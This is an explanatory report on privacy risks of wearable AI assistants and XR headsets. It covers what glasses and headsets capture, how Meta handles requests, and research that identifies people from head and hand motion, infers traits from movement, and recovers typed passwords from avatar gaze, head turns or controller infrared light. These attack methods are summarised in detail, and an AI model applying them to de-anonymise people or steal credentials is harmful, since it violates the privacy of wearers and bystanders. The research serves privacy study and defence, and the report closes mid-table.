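# Wearable AI assistants and privacy: what continuous capture reveals, and how the data is anonymised, processed and deleted

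## What wearable assistants record and who receives it

A wearable AI assistant is a device worn on the body, such as glasses, a headset or a pendant, whose sensors feed an AI model that helps the wearer. The wearer can ask what a foreign sign means, get a transcript of a meeting, or follow directions without taking out a phone. To do any of this, the device has to record part of what the wearer sees, hears and does. It also records other people within range of its camera or microphones, and these bystanders can't change its settings.

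### Devices and sensors

In late 2026, manufacturers sell three main kinds of device. One is camera glasses, which look like ordinary spectacles but have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. Meta's Ray-Bans made them mainstream, according to Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), and Samsung planned to release its own pair in December 2026. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve pairs from nine makers. All have three to six microphones, half have a display, and the eleven with a known camera resolution range from 8 to 16 megapixels. Meta has also begun to sell a pair without a camera, the $349 Ray-Ban Audio (TechSpot, *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras*, 2026).

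Headsets such as the Meta Quest and the Apple Vision Pro cover the eyes and show virtual objects, alone or mixed with a view of the room. Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. A headset must track its wearer constantly because the picture has to shift whenever the head turns. This tracking produces telemetry, a stream of position and orientation readings for the head, hands, eyes or body.

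Audio pendants and clip-on recorders rely on microphones. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists the $49.99 Bee, which turns the day's conversations into transcripts and reminders, and the $129 Friend, which listens constantly and sends its wearer unprompted messages. *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Plaud, a maker of AI voice recorders with two million users, plans a wearable that passes data straight to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

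The table below lists the common sensors and their output. It combines information from the survey by Yuan and colleagues, Meta's (2025) privacy policy for its headsets and glasses, and Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues' (2026) review of motion privacy research, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge").

| Sensor | Found in | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing camera | Glasses, headsets | Photos, video, single frames for the AI model |
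| Microphones | All three kinds | Speech of wearer and bystanders, background sound |
| Inertial sensor | Glasses, headsets | Head movement and head gestures |
| Controllers or hand tracking | Headsets | Position and orientation of the hands, points on the fingers |
| Eye tracker | Some headsets | Direction of gaze, pupil size, blink rate |
| Inward-facing face camera | Some headsets | Facial expressions |
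| Depth and distance sensors | Headsets, some glasses | Size of walls and objects, and their distance from the device |
| Muscle sensors in a wristband | Some glasses | Electrical muscle signals, which software reads as hand gestures |
| Location service of the phone | Glasses | General or precise location |

Sampling rates depend on the purpose. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses record video at 30 or 60 frames per second, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2)*. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental assistant of the same name that runs on Meta's glasses. Its software takes 24 frames per second from the camera, sends on about one of them, and converts sound to 16,000 measurements per second.

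Some raw data stays on the device. Meta states that its headsets process the raw images of the eyes, face, hands and room locally, and that features then use "abstracted" data such as gaze direction. If the wearer turns on the gaze and face features, apps can read the abstracted data from them, and the app developer's privacy policy then applies instead of Meta's. However, if a headset crashes while a camera or microphone is running, the log sent to Meta contains tiny pieces of the images or sound being captured.

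### Three modes of capture

A device can record on command, after a wake word, or continuously. When it records on command, the wearer decides when to start by pressing a button or asking for a photo.

Wake-word capture begins with a phrase such as "Hey Meta", so the microphones have to be on before anyone speaks the phrase. To save power, some glasses divide the work between two chips. Yuan and colleagues explain that a small controller listens for the phrase and starts the main processor only when it detects a match. The controller sometimes detects a match by mistake. Meta also stores the resulting accidental recordings until its systems detect and delete them, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

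With continuous capture, the wearer decides when to stop recording rather than when to start. The Bee pendant, for example, records all the sound around it unless the wearer mutes it. Camera glasses have been slower to offer continuous capture. In 2025, Meta's "live AI", a mode for extended conversation about the surroundings, ran for only an hour or two (CGMagazine, *Meta Connect 2025 Showcases Three New AI Glasses Built for Everyday Use*), though Meta was already aiming for an assistant that is always available.

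Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) divides camera use by purpose. "Active capture" covers photos and videos that the wearer wants to save, while "AI features" use the camera in the moment to interpret the surroundings. These categories fairly describe what each picture is for, but they don't specify whether anyone keeps it afterwards, and Meta sometimes does.

The three modes also apply only to pictures and sound. The device generates other data whenever it is on. In a separate disclosure, Meta (2025) states that its glasses generate data about their performance, use and environment "continuously and in real-time".

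### The path of one request

When a wearer of Meta's glasses stops in front of a building and says, "Hey Meta, what am I looking at?", the wake word starts an audio recording of the question and any background sound, such as a companion's voice. The camera also takes a picture for the assistant. This picture never appears in the wearer's camera roll, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*.

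The glasses send pictures and sound to Meta's servers through the companion app on the phone. They have to do this because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, models that can interpret an image and a question together still need more computing power than a wearable chip has. The model on the server composes an answer, which the wearer hears through the speakers. Meta may also share the question and the photo with outside companies under its terms for AI services.

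After the exchange, Meta holds the audio recording, a transcript, and details such as the length of the recording and the hardware version of the glasses. It may also hold the camera's exposure settings and an AI-written description of the picture. Transcripts and descriptions are derived data, which means anything made from the original recording, including summaries, profiles and the weights of a trained model.

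A setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences" determines what happens to the picture. If it is on, Meta can store the picture and use it to train later models, and contractors may view and label it. Meta says it first takes steps to remove identifying information. If the setting is off, Meta does not store the picture, show it to reviewers or train on it, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). Changing the setting does not affect pictures Meta has already processed, and the setting does not cover voice recordings or written descriptions of images.

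The wearer can delete the recording and transcript in the app. Otherwise, Meta keeps them for up to a year. Meta states in its notice that after deletion they "will no longer be used to improve Meta products", but this wording does not specify what happens to a model already trained on them.

If the wearer instead photographs the same building with the shutter button, the photo stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it. It then passes through a temporary cache in the app and is saved with the phone's other photos, and the copy on the glasses is deleted. Meta receives the photo only if the wearer shares it or has turned on cloud storage, which keeps it for 30 days. Engadget's reporter complains that when someone uses the AI features, Meta does not make clear that photos from the same camera can go to different recipients.

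### Why some assistants record continuously

An assistant that only answers questions can wait until it is asked one, but an assistant that guides a cook through a recipe has to keep track of what has already happened. It can notice that salt has been added twice only if it registered the first time. Similarly, an assistant that reminds people where they left their keys must have registered where they put them down. Because nobody knows in advance which moments will matter, the simplest design is to record continuously.

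Liu and colleagues, who work at two universities and at Google, designed VisionClaw to share what the wearer sees and hears at all times, so that the wearer doesn't have to take a photo or describe the scene first. The glasses send video and sound to a phone. The phone keeps about one frame per second, compresses it, and sends it to Gemini Live, Google's model for real-time conversation, along with the sound in pieces a tenth of a second long. At that rate, the phone sends roughly 3,600 pictures in an hour of use.

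Gemini processes the audio directly rather than a transcript. This shortens the wait for an answer and preserves tone of voice, but the phone has to send out the voices of the wearer and bystanders, whereas a design that transcribed speech locally could send only text. When the wearer requests a task, Gemini sends an instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program on the wearer's own computer or a private server. OpenClaw can browse the web, write email, read the calendar and search its stored memories. OpenClaw returns the result to Gemini, which reports it aloud.

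Two incidents from the team's own trial show why the device has to start recording before the wearer makes a request. One wearer realised only during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping, and said "save this conversation to memory". Another asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of view, and the system used earlier frames to carry out the task.

Continuous sensing does not have to mean permanent storage. A device could hold the last few minutes and overwrite them, or keep a line of text in place of the video. Liu and colleagues treat what to keep as an unsolved problem. They note that tasks such as email briefings may not need a camera, and VisionClaw has an audio-only mode. They also write that privacy worried the wearers less than expected because "all data remains under user control". That is hard to reconcile with their design, because the camera frames and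 sound go to Google even though the agent program can run, and its memory can be stored, on the wearer's computer.

### Identification, inference and anonymity

Recordings can reveal who a person is or traits they haven't disclosed. Identification means establishing whose data it is. Re-identification means linking data without a name to a particular person or to other data from that person. For example, someone who spots the same way of moving in two game accounts has re-identified the player, even without learning the player's name. Attribute inference means working out a trait such as age, health or mood from data collected for another purpose, and it can work even if nobody has identified the person.

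Ibragimov and colleagues explain that an attacker can often use the same movement data and learning algorithm to train a model to tell participants apart or to predict their gender, changing only the labels. Research has concentrated on recognising people. Of the 62 studies of attacks in their review, 49 test recognition, eight test the inference of health or bodily signals, and eight test the inference of demographic traits.

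A success rate for identification means little without the number of candidates. An attacker who is right half the time does no better than chance with two candidates, but far better than chance with 55,000, where a random guess succeeds about 0.0018% of the time.

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, but someone can still link the data to the person. Meta can associate usage data from its glasses with a user ID and a device ID, so deleting the name would leave the data pseudonymous at best. Anonymisation changes the data so that nobody can identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used, a test that lawyers have had to interpret. Movement data is hard to anonymise because a player who picks a new avatar and username still moves in the same way.

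### Three positions for an adversary

How much a recording exposes depends on who gets it and in what form. Ibragimov and colleagues sort possible adversaries in XR by the point at which they obtain a person's motion data. The data reaches all of them through ordinary sensing, use or sharing, so none needs to steal a password or intercept network traffic.

The device maker receives the most complete data. It controls the headset, the platform or the operating system, so it receives movement data at full quality before any protective software can act on it, and it may also decide whether such software runs. Manufacturers are easy to identify, so the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and reputational damage discourages them from misusing the data, but it does not remove their ability to do so.

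Parties with live access include app developers, who receive motion data through a programming interface, and other users, who can record an avatar on their screens and recover the movement from its joints. These parties are hard to trace because the person recorded may never learn who made a recording or how an app used the data. Their data is usually poorer, since a developer may get only some of the sensor channels, and a recording of an avatar may be short, partly hidden or from a bad angle.

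Some adversaries use stored data from public datasets, app logs or game leaderboards. They don't need to collect the data themselves, and when a dataset is public, it may be impossible to find out who used it for an attack. These datasets can be large, and one set of recordings that players uploaded themselves covers 105,000 people. But adversaries can extract only what the stored version preserves, which may lack some channels or have a lower sampling rate than the original.

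The scheme concerns motion data, but it fits cameras and microphones reasonably well. VisionClaw's developers had live access to the glasses because they took the video stream through Meta's toolkit for outside developers. A contractor who labels saved pictures works with stored data. Meta makes the device, receives the request live and keeps the log, so the main limit on it, among those Ibragimov and colleagues describe, is accountability.

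## How head and hand movement identifies a person

Telemetry doesn't include a name, so to identify the person, an attacker needs earlier recordings from known people and a program that finds which of them a new recording most resembles. In the largest test so far, such a program picked the right person out of 55,541 virtual reality players about 94% of the time. However, the players were all using the same game, and the program already had recordings of them all. Accuracy drops when people move more freely or switch to another app, and a search that includes people the program has no recordings of can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

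### From readings to an identifier

A typical headset system tracks the headset and the controller in each hand. For each of these three objects, it records three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation, so every frame contains 18 readings. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rate as 60 to 144 frames per second. At 90 frames per second, a minute of play produces 97,200 readings.

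Researchers usually condense this stream before analysing it. They cut it into one-second pieces and, for each piece, calculate the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of how much the values vary) of each of the 18 readings. This gives a vector, or list, of 90 numbers. Some of these mostly reflect the person's body, such as the maximum height of the headset. Others reflect how the person moves, such as how much the position of the right hand varies.

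A classifier then matches the vector to a person. Researchers train it on many vectors from each known person, labelled with that person's identity. The most successful classifier in this study consists of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions such as whether the headset rose above 1.7 metres. Training adds trees step by step to reduce the remaining errors. For a new vector, the classifier gives each known person a probability. One second of movement is weak evidence, so researchers combine the probabilities from many one-second pieces and choose the person with the highest total.

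In a trial on 500 players, Nair and colleagues used the 90-number vector to identify the right player 69.3% of the time from one sample and 93.4% of the time from a player's combined samples. Describing orientation with four numbers instead of three angles raised the single-sample figure to 80.1%. They then added 22 facts about the virtual object the player was hitting, and summarised the second before the hit separately from the second after it. This let the classifier compare people who were doing the same thing, and accuracy rose to 93.2% for one sample and 100% for the combined samples.

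Head and hands dominate this research partly because headsets have tracked them the longest. Of the 62 attack studies that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 40 use head movement, 28 hand movement and 28 eye movement. Only three use the whole body, and one uses the face. Nearly half of the studies combine at least two of these signals.

### From 511 people to 55,541

The first researchers to identify people from headset movement did so in 2015 with 20 participants, and most early studies had fewer than 50. In 2020, Miller and colleagues studied 511 people as they watched 360-degree videos. A classifier trained on less than five minutes of data per person identified them correctly up to 95% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. But each participant completed all ten short sessions on a single day, so the researchers didn't test whether the classifier could identify people on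 a different day.

Nair and colleagues found a much larger source of data in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time with music. An open-source extension called BeatLeader lets players compete on public leaderboards. It uploads a recording of the player's movements with each score so that other players can check the score is genuine. BeatLeader's administrators gave the team 2.67 million recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries, using over 20 types of device. The median player had uploaded 14 recordings, and the median recording lasted just under three minutes.

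If training and test data come from the same session, a classifier can identify a player by learning where in the room they stood. The team therefore split the data by session, counting a new session whenever more than ten minutes passed between recordings. They trained on 70% of each player's sessions and tested on others. The two sets almost always came from different days. The training data was 150 samples per player, or about five minutes of movement.

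A single classifier for all the players would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so the team divided the players among ten smaller classifiers, reshuffled them among another ten, and trained five more on groups of players whom the first twenty tended to confuse. Training took about 12 hours on ten computers, and each identification took less than a second. An attacker would therefore need a good dataset more than exceptional hardware.

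Accuracy rose quickly with the length of the test recording:

| Movement available | Correct player identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

The correct player was among the classifier's top three candidates 97.25% of the time. This figure may be slightly low, because some people probably have two accounts, and a match to a player's other account counts as an error.

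### Body measurements and movement habits

The classifier's most useful numbers are simple body measurements. The top two record the headset's greatest height, which depends on the player's height and posture, and the next six seem to capture how far the arms reach. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight numbers provide about 12 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 12 bits can separate about 4,000 people, which is plenty for a laboratory study. The team suspects that height and arm length were enough to tell Miller's 511 video watchers apart.

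Identifying one player among 55,541 takes almost 16 bits of information. Body measurements alone would leave an average of about 14 players who fit each description, and the classifier has to separate them by how they move. In the full model, movement contributed 73.9% of the information, body measurements 22.9%, and facts about the blocks 3.2%.

Movement can also identify people when differences in body size are removed. *Understanding User Identification in Virtual Reality Through Behavioral Biometrics* (2021) describes a bowling and archery study in which all 16 participants had the same virtual height and arm length. The researchers still identified them across days with up to 90% accuracy.

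People's movements become more distinctive with practice. In the Beat Saber data, accuracy exceeded 99.5% for the roughly 5,000 players with 100 or more recordings, and was much lower for those with five or fewer. A single five-minute session could provide all the training samples the classifier needed, so Nair and colleagues attribute the difference to experienced players repeating their motions more consistently, rather than to their larger number of recordings.

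Later in 2023, the team tested how little new movement data an attacker needs to identify someone if the attacker already has a long record of that person's movement. For *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), they trained a neural network on 200 minutes of movement from each of the 500 players with the most recordings. The network identified the right player 92.8% of the time from 30 seconds of the left hand's rotation alone. When given only the magnitude of that rotation, which is one number per frame, it was right 84.2% of the time. These players may be among the few people with so much movement data on record, but someone who wears a headset for work would produce 200 minutes in a day.

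### Other activities and longer gaps

The 94% result comes from a game that suits identification unusually well. Everyone reacts to the same kind of block with the same kind of swing, and some of the classifier's inputs, such as the angle of the cut, exist only in Beat Saber. The players were also volunteers who had modified their game to compete, so they were probably more practised than the average headset owner. Nair and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to other apps.

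Results from a virtual classroom suggest that head and hand movement identifies people less accurately during group discussion. Miller and colleagues tried to identify 232 people there in 2023, and Nair and colleagues list the accuracy as 70%. *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (Wang, 2026), which compares about 30 identification studies, gives 76% as the best result for the same number of people talking in groups. Both figures are far above chance but well below the 95% that the 2020 study achieved with more than twice as many candidates. People in a discussion choose their own movements, so a classifier has less repetition to learn from.

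Time also affects accuracy. Liebers, Burschik, Gruenefeld and Schneegass followed 15 Beat Saber players for eight weeks in a field study, with a listed accuracy of 71%. An earlier laboratory study recorded 22 people pointing, grabbing, walking and typing in two sessions, and reached 40% at best. A small group therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The Beat Saber classifier was more accurate with thousands of times more candidates because the activity was repetitive and the classifier was given a description of each movement's context.

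Smart glasses have no controllers, so they often track only the wearer's head movement. Wang lists several studies that used head movement alone. In one, 35 people used an everyday augmented reality app, and the best classifier scored 0.97 out of 1. This shows that head movement differs between individuals, but 35 people are too few to show that it could pick one wearer out of thousands.

### Hands without controllers

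Many headsets can now track bare hands, which gives an attacker more detail than a controller does. In *Identifying Users by Their Hand Tracking Data in Augmented and Virtual Reality*, Liebers, Brockel and colleagues (2022) used the built-in tracking of two commercial headsets, which follows 26 points on each hand 30 times per second. Their 16 participants pressed buttons, typed and moved sliders on two separate days. A classifier identified them across the two days with up to 95% accuracy, and accuracy was higher when they used both hands. Pressing buttons, typing and moving sliders are ordinary actions in almost any app, so a person doesn't have to play a game to produce usable data.

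The shape of the hand may be enough to identify a person, without any movement. In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 people holding 17 still poses in front of two fixed sensors. Their classifier used the positions of the joints, the widths of the fingers, and the distances and angles between them. It correctly identified people in its training data 99.49% of the time. The figure for new recordings is probably lower, because the team evaluated the classifier on the complete dataset, including the samples it was trained on.

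Camera glasses can collect this kind of data without a hand tracker, since the wearer's hands are often in the picture. In *Person Identification from Egocentric Human-Object Interactions using 3D Hand Pose*, Hamza, Hamid and Akram (2025) used the hand-joint positions supplied with two sets of first-person videos to try to identify the person handling the objects. They report a score of 97.52% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. This is weaker evidence than the score suggests, because the study included only 12 people and three of them came from a different dataset from the rest, so differences between the recordings could have helped tell people apart. The team also cut some videos into overlapping segments, which would inflate the score if neighbouring segments ended up in both the training and the test data.

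### Matching people across apps

If people can be identified by their movement across different apps, it could link someone's game account to their anonymous account in a support group. In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 people in five apps: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes in each app.

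The team used similarity learning, which can identify people who weren't in the training data. The model converts each stretch of movement into a point in an abstract space. Training places points from the same person close together and points from different people far apart. The researchers then identify the person in a new recording by finding the nearest point from a known person. They trained the model on 23 people, tuned it on nine and tested it on the remaining 17. A random guess among those 17 would be right about 6% of the time.

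| Comparison | One short recording | Ten minutes of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Same app | 83.1% | 100% |
| Different apps | 18.0% | 30.8% |

After ten minutes, accuracy across apps ranged from 9.0% to 57.7% depending on the pair. It exceeded 50% between the two shooting games, where people move in similar ways. Movement differed more between some other apps, with the left controller travelling about 42 metres a minute in Beat Saber and 7 metres in the conversation. The correct person was among the top three candidates 56% of the time after ten minutes, so the method can shorten a list of suspects even when its first choice is wrong. Schach and colleagues cite a similar result from Baldoni and colleagues' *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025), where accuracy fell from over 90% in some single apps to around 30% across two.

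The participants used all five apps one after another with the same headset, which should make matching easier than it would be weeks later. But the team converted the data into velocities relative to the headset, which removes the wearer's height. Height doesn't change when someone opens another app, and these participants ranged from 161 to 191 centimetres, so an attacker who kept height in the data might do better. The 18% figure comes from one similarity-learning model and isn't an upper limit. In the journal version of the paper, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) call the present risk limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models generalise better.

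### How the number of candidates changes the result

With two candidates, a perfect method is right only twice as often as random guessing. The Beat Saber classifier had 55,541 candidates and picked the right person about 52,000 times as often as guessing would. The virtual classroom result is about 160 times the rate expected from guessing, and the 18% result across apps is three times that expected rate.

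A simple model shows why identifying a person is much harder in a large group. Suppose that each wrong candidate has a probability *p* of resembling the recording more closely than the right person does, and that these events are independent. With *N* candidates, an attacker who picks the closest match is right with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). If *p* is 0.1%, for illustration, the attacker is right 99.9% of the time with two candidates. With 55,000, an average of about 55 wrong candidates will match better than the right person, so the attacker will almost never succeed.

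In the model, *p* can be as high as 1 in 10,000 for 95% accuracy among 511 people, but it has to be about 1 in a million for 94.33% accuracy among 55,541. This comparison gives only a rough sense of how much more the second result requires, because real people aren't independent as they are in the model. Players of similar build and style resemble one another.

Ibragimov and colleagues found that only one of the 134 papers they reviewed explicitly tested how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. Wang has since tested this with people assembling virtual toys. Using the same method for each group size, accuracy on one task fell from 98% with 24 people to 95% with 48 and 93% with 100. The training and test data came from different parts of the same recording, so the decline might be steeper if they came from separate days.

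### Searches that include strangers

In all the Beat Saber accuracy tests, the classifier had already trained on recordings of the person being sought, so that person was "enrolled". Some real uses meet this condition. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) compares classifiers that could control access to factory equipment, where the employer knows who the workers are. But an attacker searching a public virtual venue does not know whether a given visitor is enrolled. Schach and colleagues point out that a standard classifier has no "unknown" output, so it labels every stranger as somebody in its training data.

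The usual remedy is to set a threshold, so that the system rejects a recording as unknown if the best match isn't close enough. Moharrer and colleagues tested this by leaving out one of their 21 people at a time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.49% to 91.29%. The system correctly rejected 85.13% of the samples from the person left out and matched the remaining 14.87% to somebody else. It also wrongly rejected 8.32% of the samples from the other 20 people.

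Even a low error rate produces many false matches when the search is large. A model in the later study by Nair and colleagues predicted whether two 30-second recordings came from the same player, and it was right for 92.8% of pairs. In half of the test pairs, both recordings came from the same player. If the errors were spread evenly between the two kinds of pair, the model would wrongly match 7.2% of pairs from different people. An attacker who compared one stranger with a recording from each of 55,541 players would then get about 4,000 false matches.

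The number of strangers matters as much as the error rate. The table considers an attacker who records 100,000 visitors to a virtual venue, only some of whom are enrolled. It assumes that the system wrongly rejects 8.32% of enrolled visitors, as in the hand study. The first row also uses that study's 14.87% false-match rate, although nobody has shown that it would hold for a crowd of this size. The 0.1% rate in the other rows is purely an assumption.

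| Assumed false match rate for strangers | Enrolled visitors | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.87% | 1,000 | 917 | 14,721 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 917 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

These shares are the best case, because the system could also mistake one enrolled person for another. The last two rows use the same system, and its matches go from mostly right to mostly wrong only because fewer visitors are enrolled.

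False matches protect people less than the table suggests, because an attacker can combine movement data with other information. BeatLeader recordings also contain the headset model, the software version and the player's chosen height setting. Nair and colleagues left these out of their classifier to test movement alone, but an attacker could use them to rule out many wrong candidates.

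## What hands and eyes reveal beyond identity

An attacker who can't match a recording to a name can still learn something about the person in it. Headset movement predicts height and age fairly well, but health and politics poorly. Typed text is often easier to recover, because every key has a fixed place and the typist has to point at it. In most of this research the person at risk is the wearer, but camera glasses can also put anyone typing a password nearby at risk.

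### From recognising people to predicting traits

Changing the training labels can turn a model that recognises people into one that predicts traits, because a classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups, whether these are individual players or "older" and "younger" people. Headset height, for example, helps with both tasks.

An attacker can train a model on recordings of people whose traits are known, then use it to predict a stranger's traits without any earlier recordings of that stranger.

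Few researchers have tested this in XR. Of the 62 attack studies that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, seven try to infer mental or emotional states and three try to infer behaviour, intentions or preferences.

### Traits in the movements of 1,006 players

The broadest test is *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023). The team surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their bodies, health, habits and background, then downloaded up to 100 recordings of each player from the public leaderboard. They used only the first 1,024 frames of each recording, roughly 7 to 17 seconds of play.

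The researchers turned the answers into 50 two-way choices, such as "never married" against everyone else, and trained a separate model for each. For most measurements, they left out people near the middle. The height model, for example, used only 191 of the 838 players who gave their height, so it was separating clearly short people from clearly tall ones. They trained each model on some players and tested it on others, with equal numbers in the two categories, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

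| Trait | Correct from one recording | Correct from all of a player's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on the controllers | 85.9% | 91.7% |
| Height | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Weight | 73.6% | 85.0% |
| Country | 60.3% | 81.7% |
| Age | 64.9% | 78.3% |
| Marital status | 60.2% | 73.3% |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Playing while intoxicated | 55.9% | 64.0% |
| Sex | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Mental health condition or disability | 52.6% | 63.0% |
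| Physical health condition or disability | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| COVID-19 in the past year | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Colour blindness | 50.4% | 52.0% |

When all of a player's recordings were combined, 41 of the 50 traits passed the usual test of statistical significance. If movement contained no information about any of them, two or three would have passed by chance, so the overall result is solid. A single weak result is less reliable, such as the one for political orientation, which only just passed at 58%.

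The models did best on body size and equipment, which affect movement directly. They probably predicted marital status and employment indirectly, because both depend on age. Nair and colleagues can't say which results are indirect. This matters when using such a model elsewhere, because a link between age and employment among these players may not hold among office workers. The answers were also self-reported, and over 80% of the respondents were men.

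At 63% accuracy, the model's prediction of a mental health condition is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose that one player in five has such a condition, and that the model is equally accurate for players with and without one. Only about 30% of the players it flagged would have a condition. That is too unreliable for a diagnosis, but an advertiser trying to reach people with these conditions would still do better using the model than choosing at random.

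### Attention, mental load and health from gaze

Gaze is most informative about attention. An app that has the location of every object in its scene can identify which advertisement or avatar the wearer keeps looking at. Researchers usually interpret a longer fixation (a pause of the gaze on one spot) as a sign of deeper mental processing, but its length doesn't show whether the wearer is interested, worried or confused.

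An app may be able to estimate where a wearer is looking without permission to use the eye tracker. To save computing power, some headsets draw in full detail only the area the wearer is looking at, so the graphics workload depends on the direction of gaze. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) estimated gaze from the resulting changes in rendering performance, which apps can normally read. Its average errors on two headsets were between 2.9 and 4.4 degrees, compared with 2 to 3 degrees for a typical headset eye tracker.

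The evidence on health and mental load is weaker. In *EyeSpy*, Maynard and colleagues report that earlier researchers inferred cognitive load, emotions, personality and neurological conditions from fixations. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) adds body mass index and sexual preference, depending on what people are shown. Neither paper gives accuracies for these inferences, and none of the studies listed in *EyeSpy* used immersive headsets.

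Maynard and colleagues argue that the findings still apply to headsets because visual attention works the same way in both settings. That is plausible when everyone looks at the same pictures, but less certain in everyday use, where changes in light or scene also affect the eyes. The team didn't try to predict any trait from the gaze data they recovered.

### How movement discloses typed text

To type, a person moves a finger, a controller or their gaze from key to key. Each movement has a direction and a length, and keyboard layouts are public, so an observer who sees the movements but not the keyboard can work out which keys would produce that path.

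Small errors usually put the guess on a neighbouring key, so researchers often count how often the right character is among the first few guesses. In ordinary sentences, a dictionary then rules out most of the wrong combinations. A dictionary doesn't work for passwords, but lists of leaked passwords show which ones people tend to choose.

Apple Vision Pro users can type by looking at a key and pinching two fingers together. Apple doesn't let apps read the eye-tracking data. But during a video call, the headset can show other people a Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the wearer's. *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) recovered typed text from video of the avatar alone.

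Their 30 participants typed on a Vision Pro while the team recorded their Personas in Zoom meetings. The attack needed no earlier data about the person typing. These are the results for single characters from the 23 participants who typed all four kinds of text:

| Text | Correct at first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
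| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

A whole password is much harder to recover than a single character. If the errors were independent, the first guesses would give a complete eight-character password about once in 5,000 attempts. All eight characters would be among the top five guesses about 12% of the time, leaving about 390,000 combinations to try. A login page would block an attacker long before they had tried them all, but a computer could quickly check them against a stolen password file. For six-digit passcodes, the team recovered 8.3% of complete codes on the first attempt and 25.0% within 32 attempts.

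The attack requires a headset that tracks the eyes, shows them on a shared avatar and lets the wearer type by gaze. In 2024, only the Vision Pro did all three. The attack was less reliable on double letters, because the gaze doesn't move between them. Its character accuracy rose by around 10% over the first few sentences as wearers practised.

Wang and colleagues reported the flaw to Apple in April 2024. Apple fixed it in July with visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fixes Vision Pro Security Flaw That Could Expose What You Typed* (2024). Nobody is known to have used the attack outside the research. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in a Spanish register of security flaws, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.3.

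The update hides the avatar's eyes, but people also tend to turn their heads slightly towards whatever they look at. In *GAZEleak*, Heo, Lee and Kim (2026) filmed headset wearers from the front as they entered six-digit passcodes by gaze, then guessed the codes from their head movements. The top ten guesses included the right code for 10 of 18 passcodes, and the Vision Pro allows up to ten failed attempts. The three participants were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The top ten included every code from one participant and none from another. Head movement can therefore disclose a passcode, but three people are too few to show how often it would.

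Infrared light from a headset's controllers can also reveal what the wearer types. The controllers emit the light so that the headset's cameras can locate the hands, but it also spreads into the room. Ni, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Non-intrusive and Unconstrained Keystroke Inference in VR Platforms via Infrared Side Channel*, picked it up with a custom-built array of sensors as people typed on a Meta Quest 2 and a Pico 4. Their attack, designed for distances of 2 to 4 metres, identified the right key at the first guess 85.8% of the time and the right word 81.7% of the time.

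An attacker would have to place this equipment near the typist, and it can't detect typing on a headset without controllers. Apple could suspend an avatar with a software update, but a similar update can't turn off the infrared light because these headsets need it to work.

### A keyboard that adds false characters

*VRSafe* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyboard meant to mislead an observer who may see every key press. While the wearer enters a password, the keyboard prompts for extra "ghost characters" and disables every other key until the wearer presses the right one. It leaves these characters out of the real password, so an observer sees a longer password and can't easily tell which characters are false. The software picks ghost characters that fit the text around them, because a stray letter in the middle of a birth date would be easy to spot.

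The second part of the system detects stolen credentials. After a successful login, the service stores the longer password and some likely variations as decoys. The wearer has no reason to enter a decoy, so a login attempt with one suggests somebody has watched them type. In simulations with 20 decoys, the service detected 52.04% of attackers at their first attempt and 83.97% within ten attempts. With 100 decoys, the figures rose to 72.43% and 96.05%.

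More ghost characters give better protection, but they make the wearer move the cursor further. The next table shows this for simulated passwords of 10 to 16 characters that combine two types of character, such as letters and digits. It assumes an attacker who sees every key press and has 1,000 guesses.

| Amount of ghost characters | Extra cursor movement | Passwords guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 73.22% |
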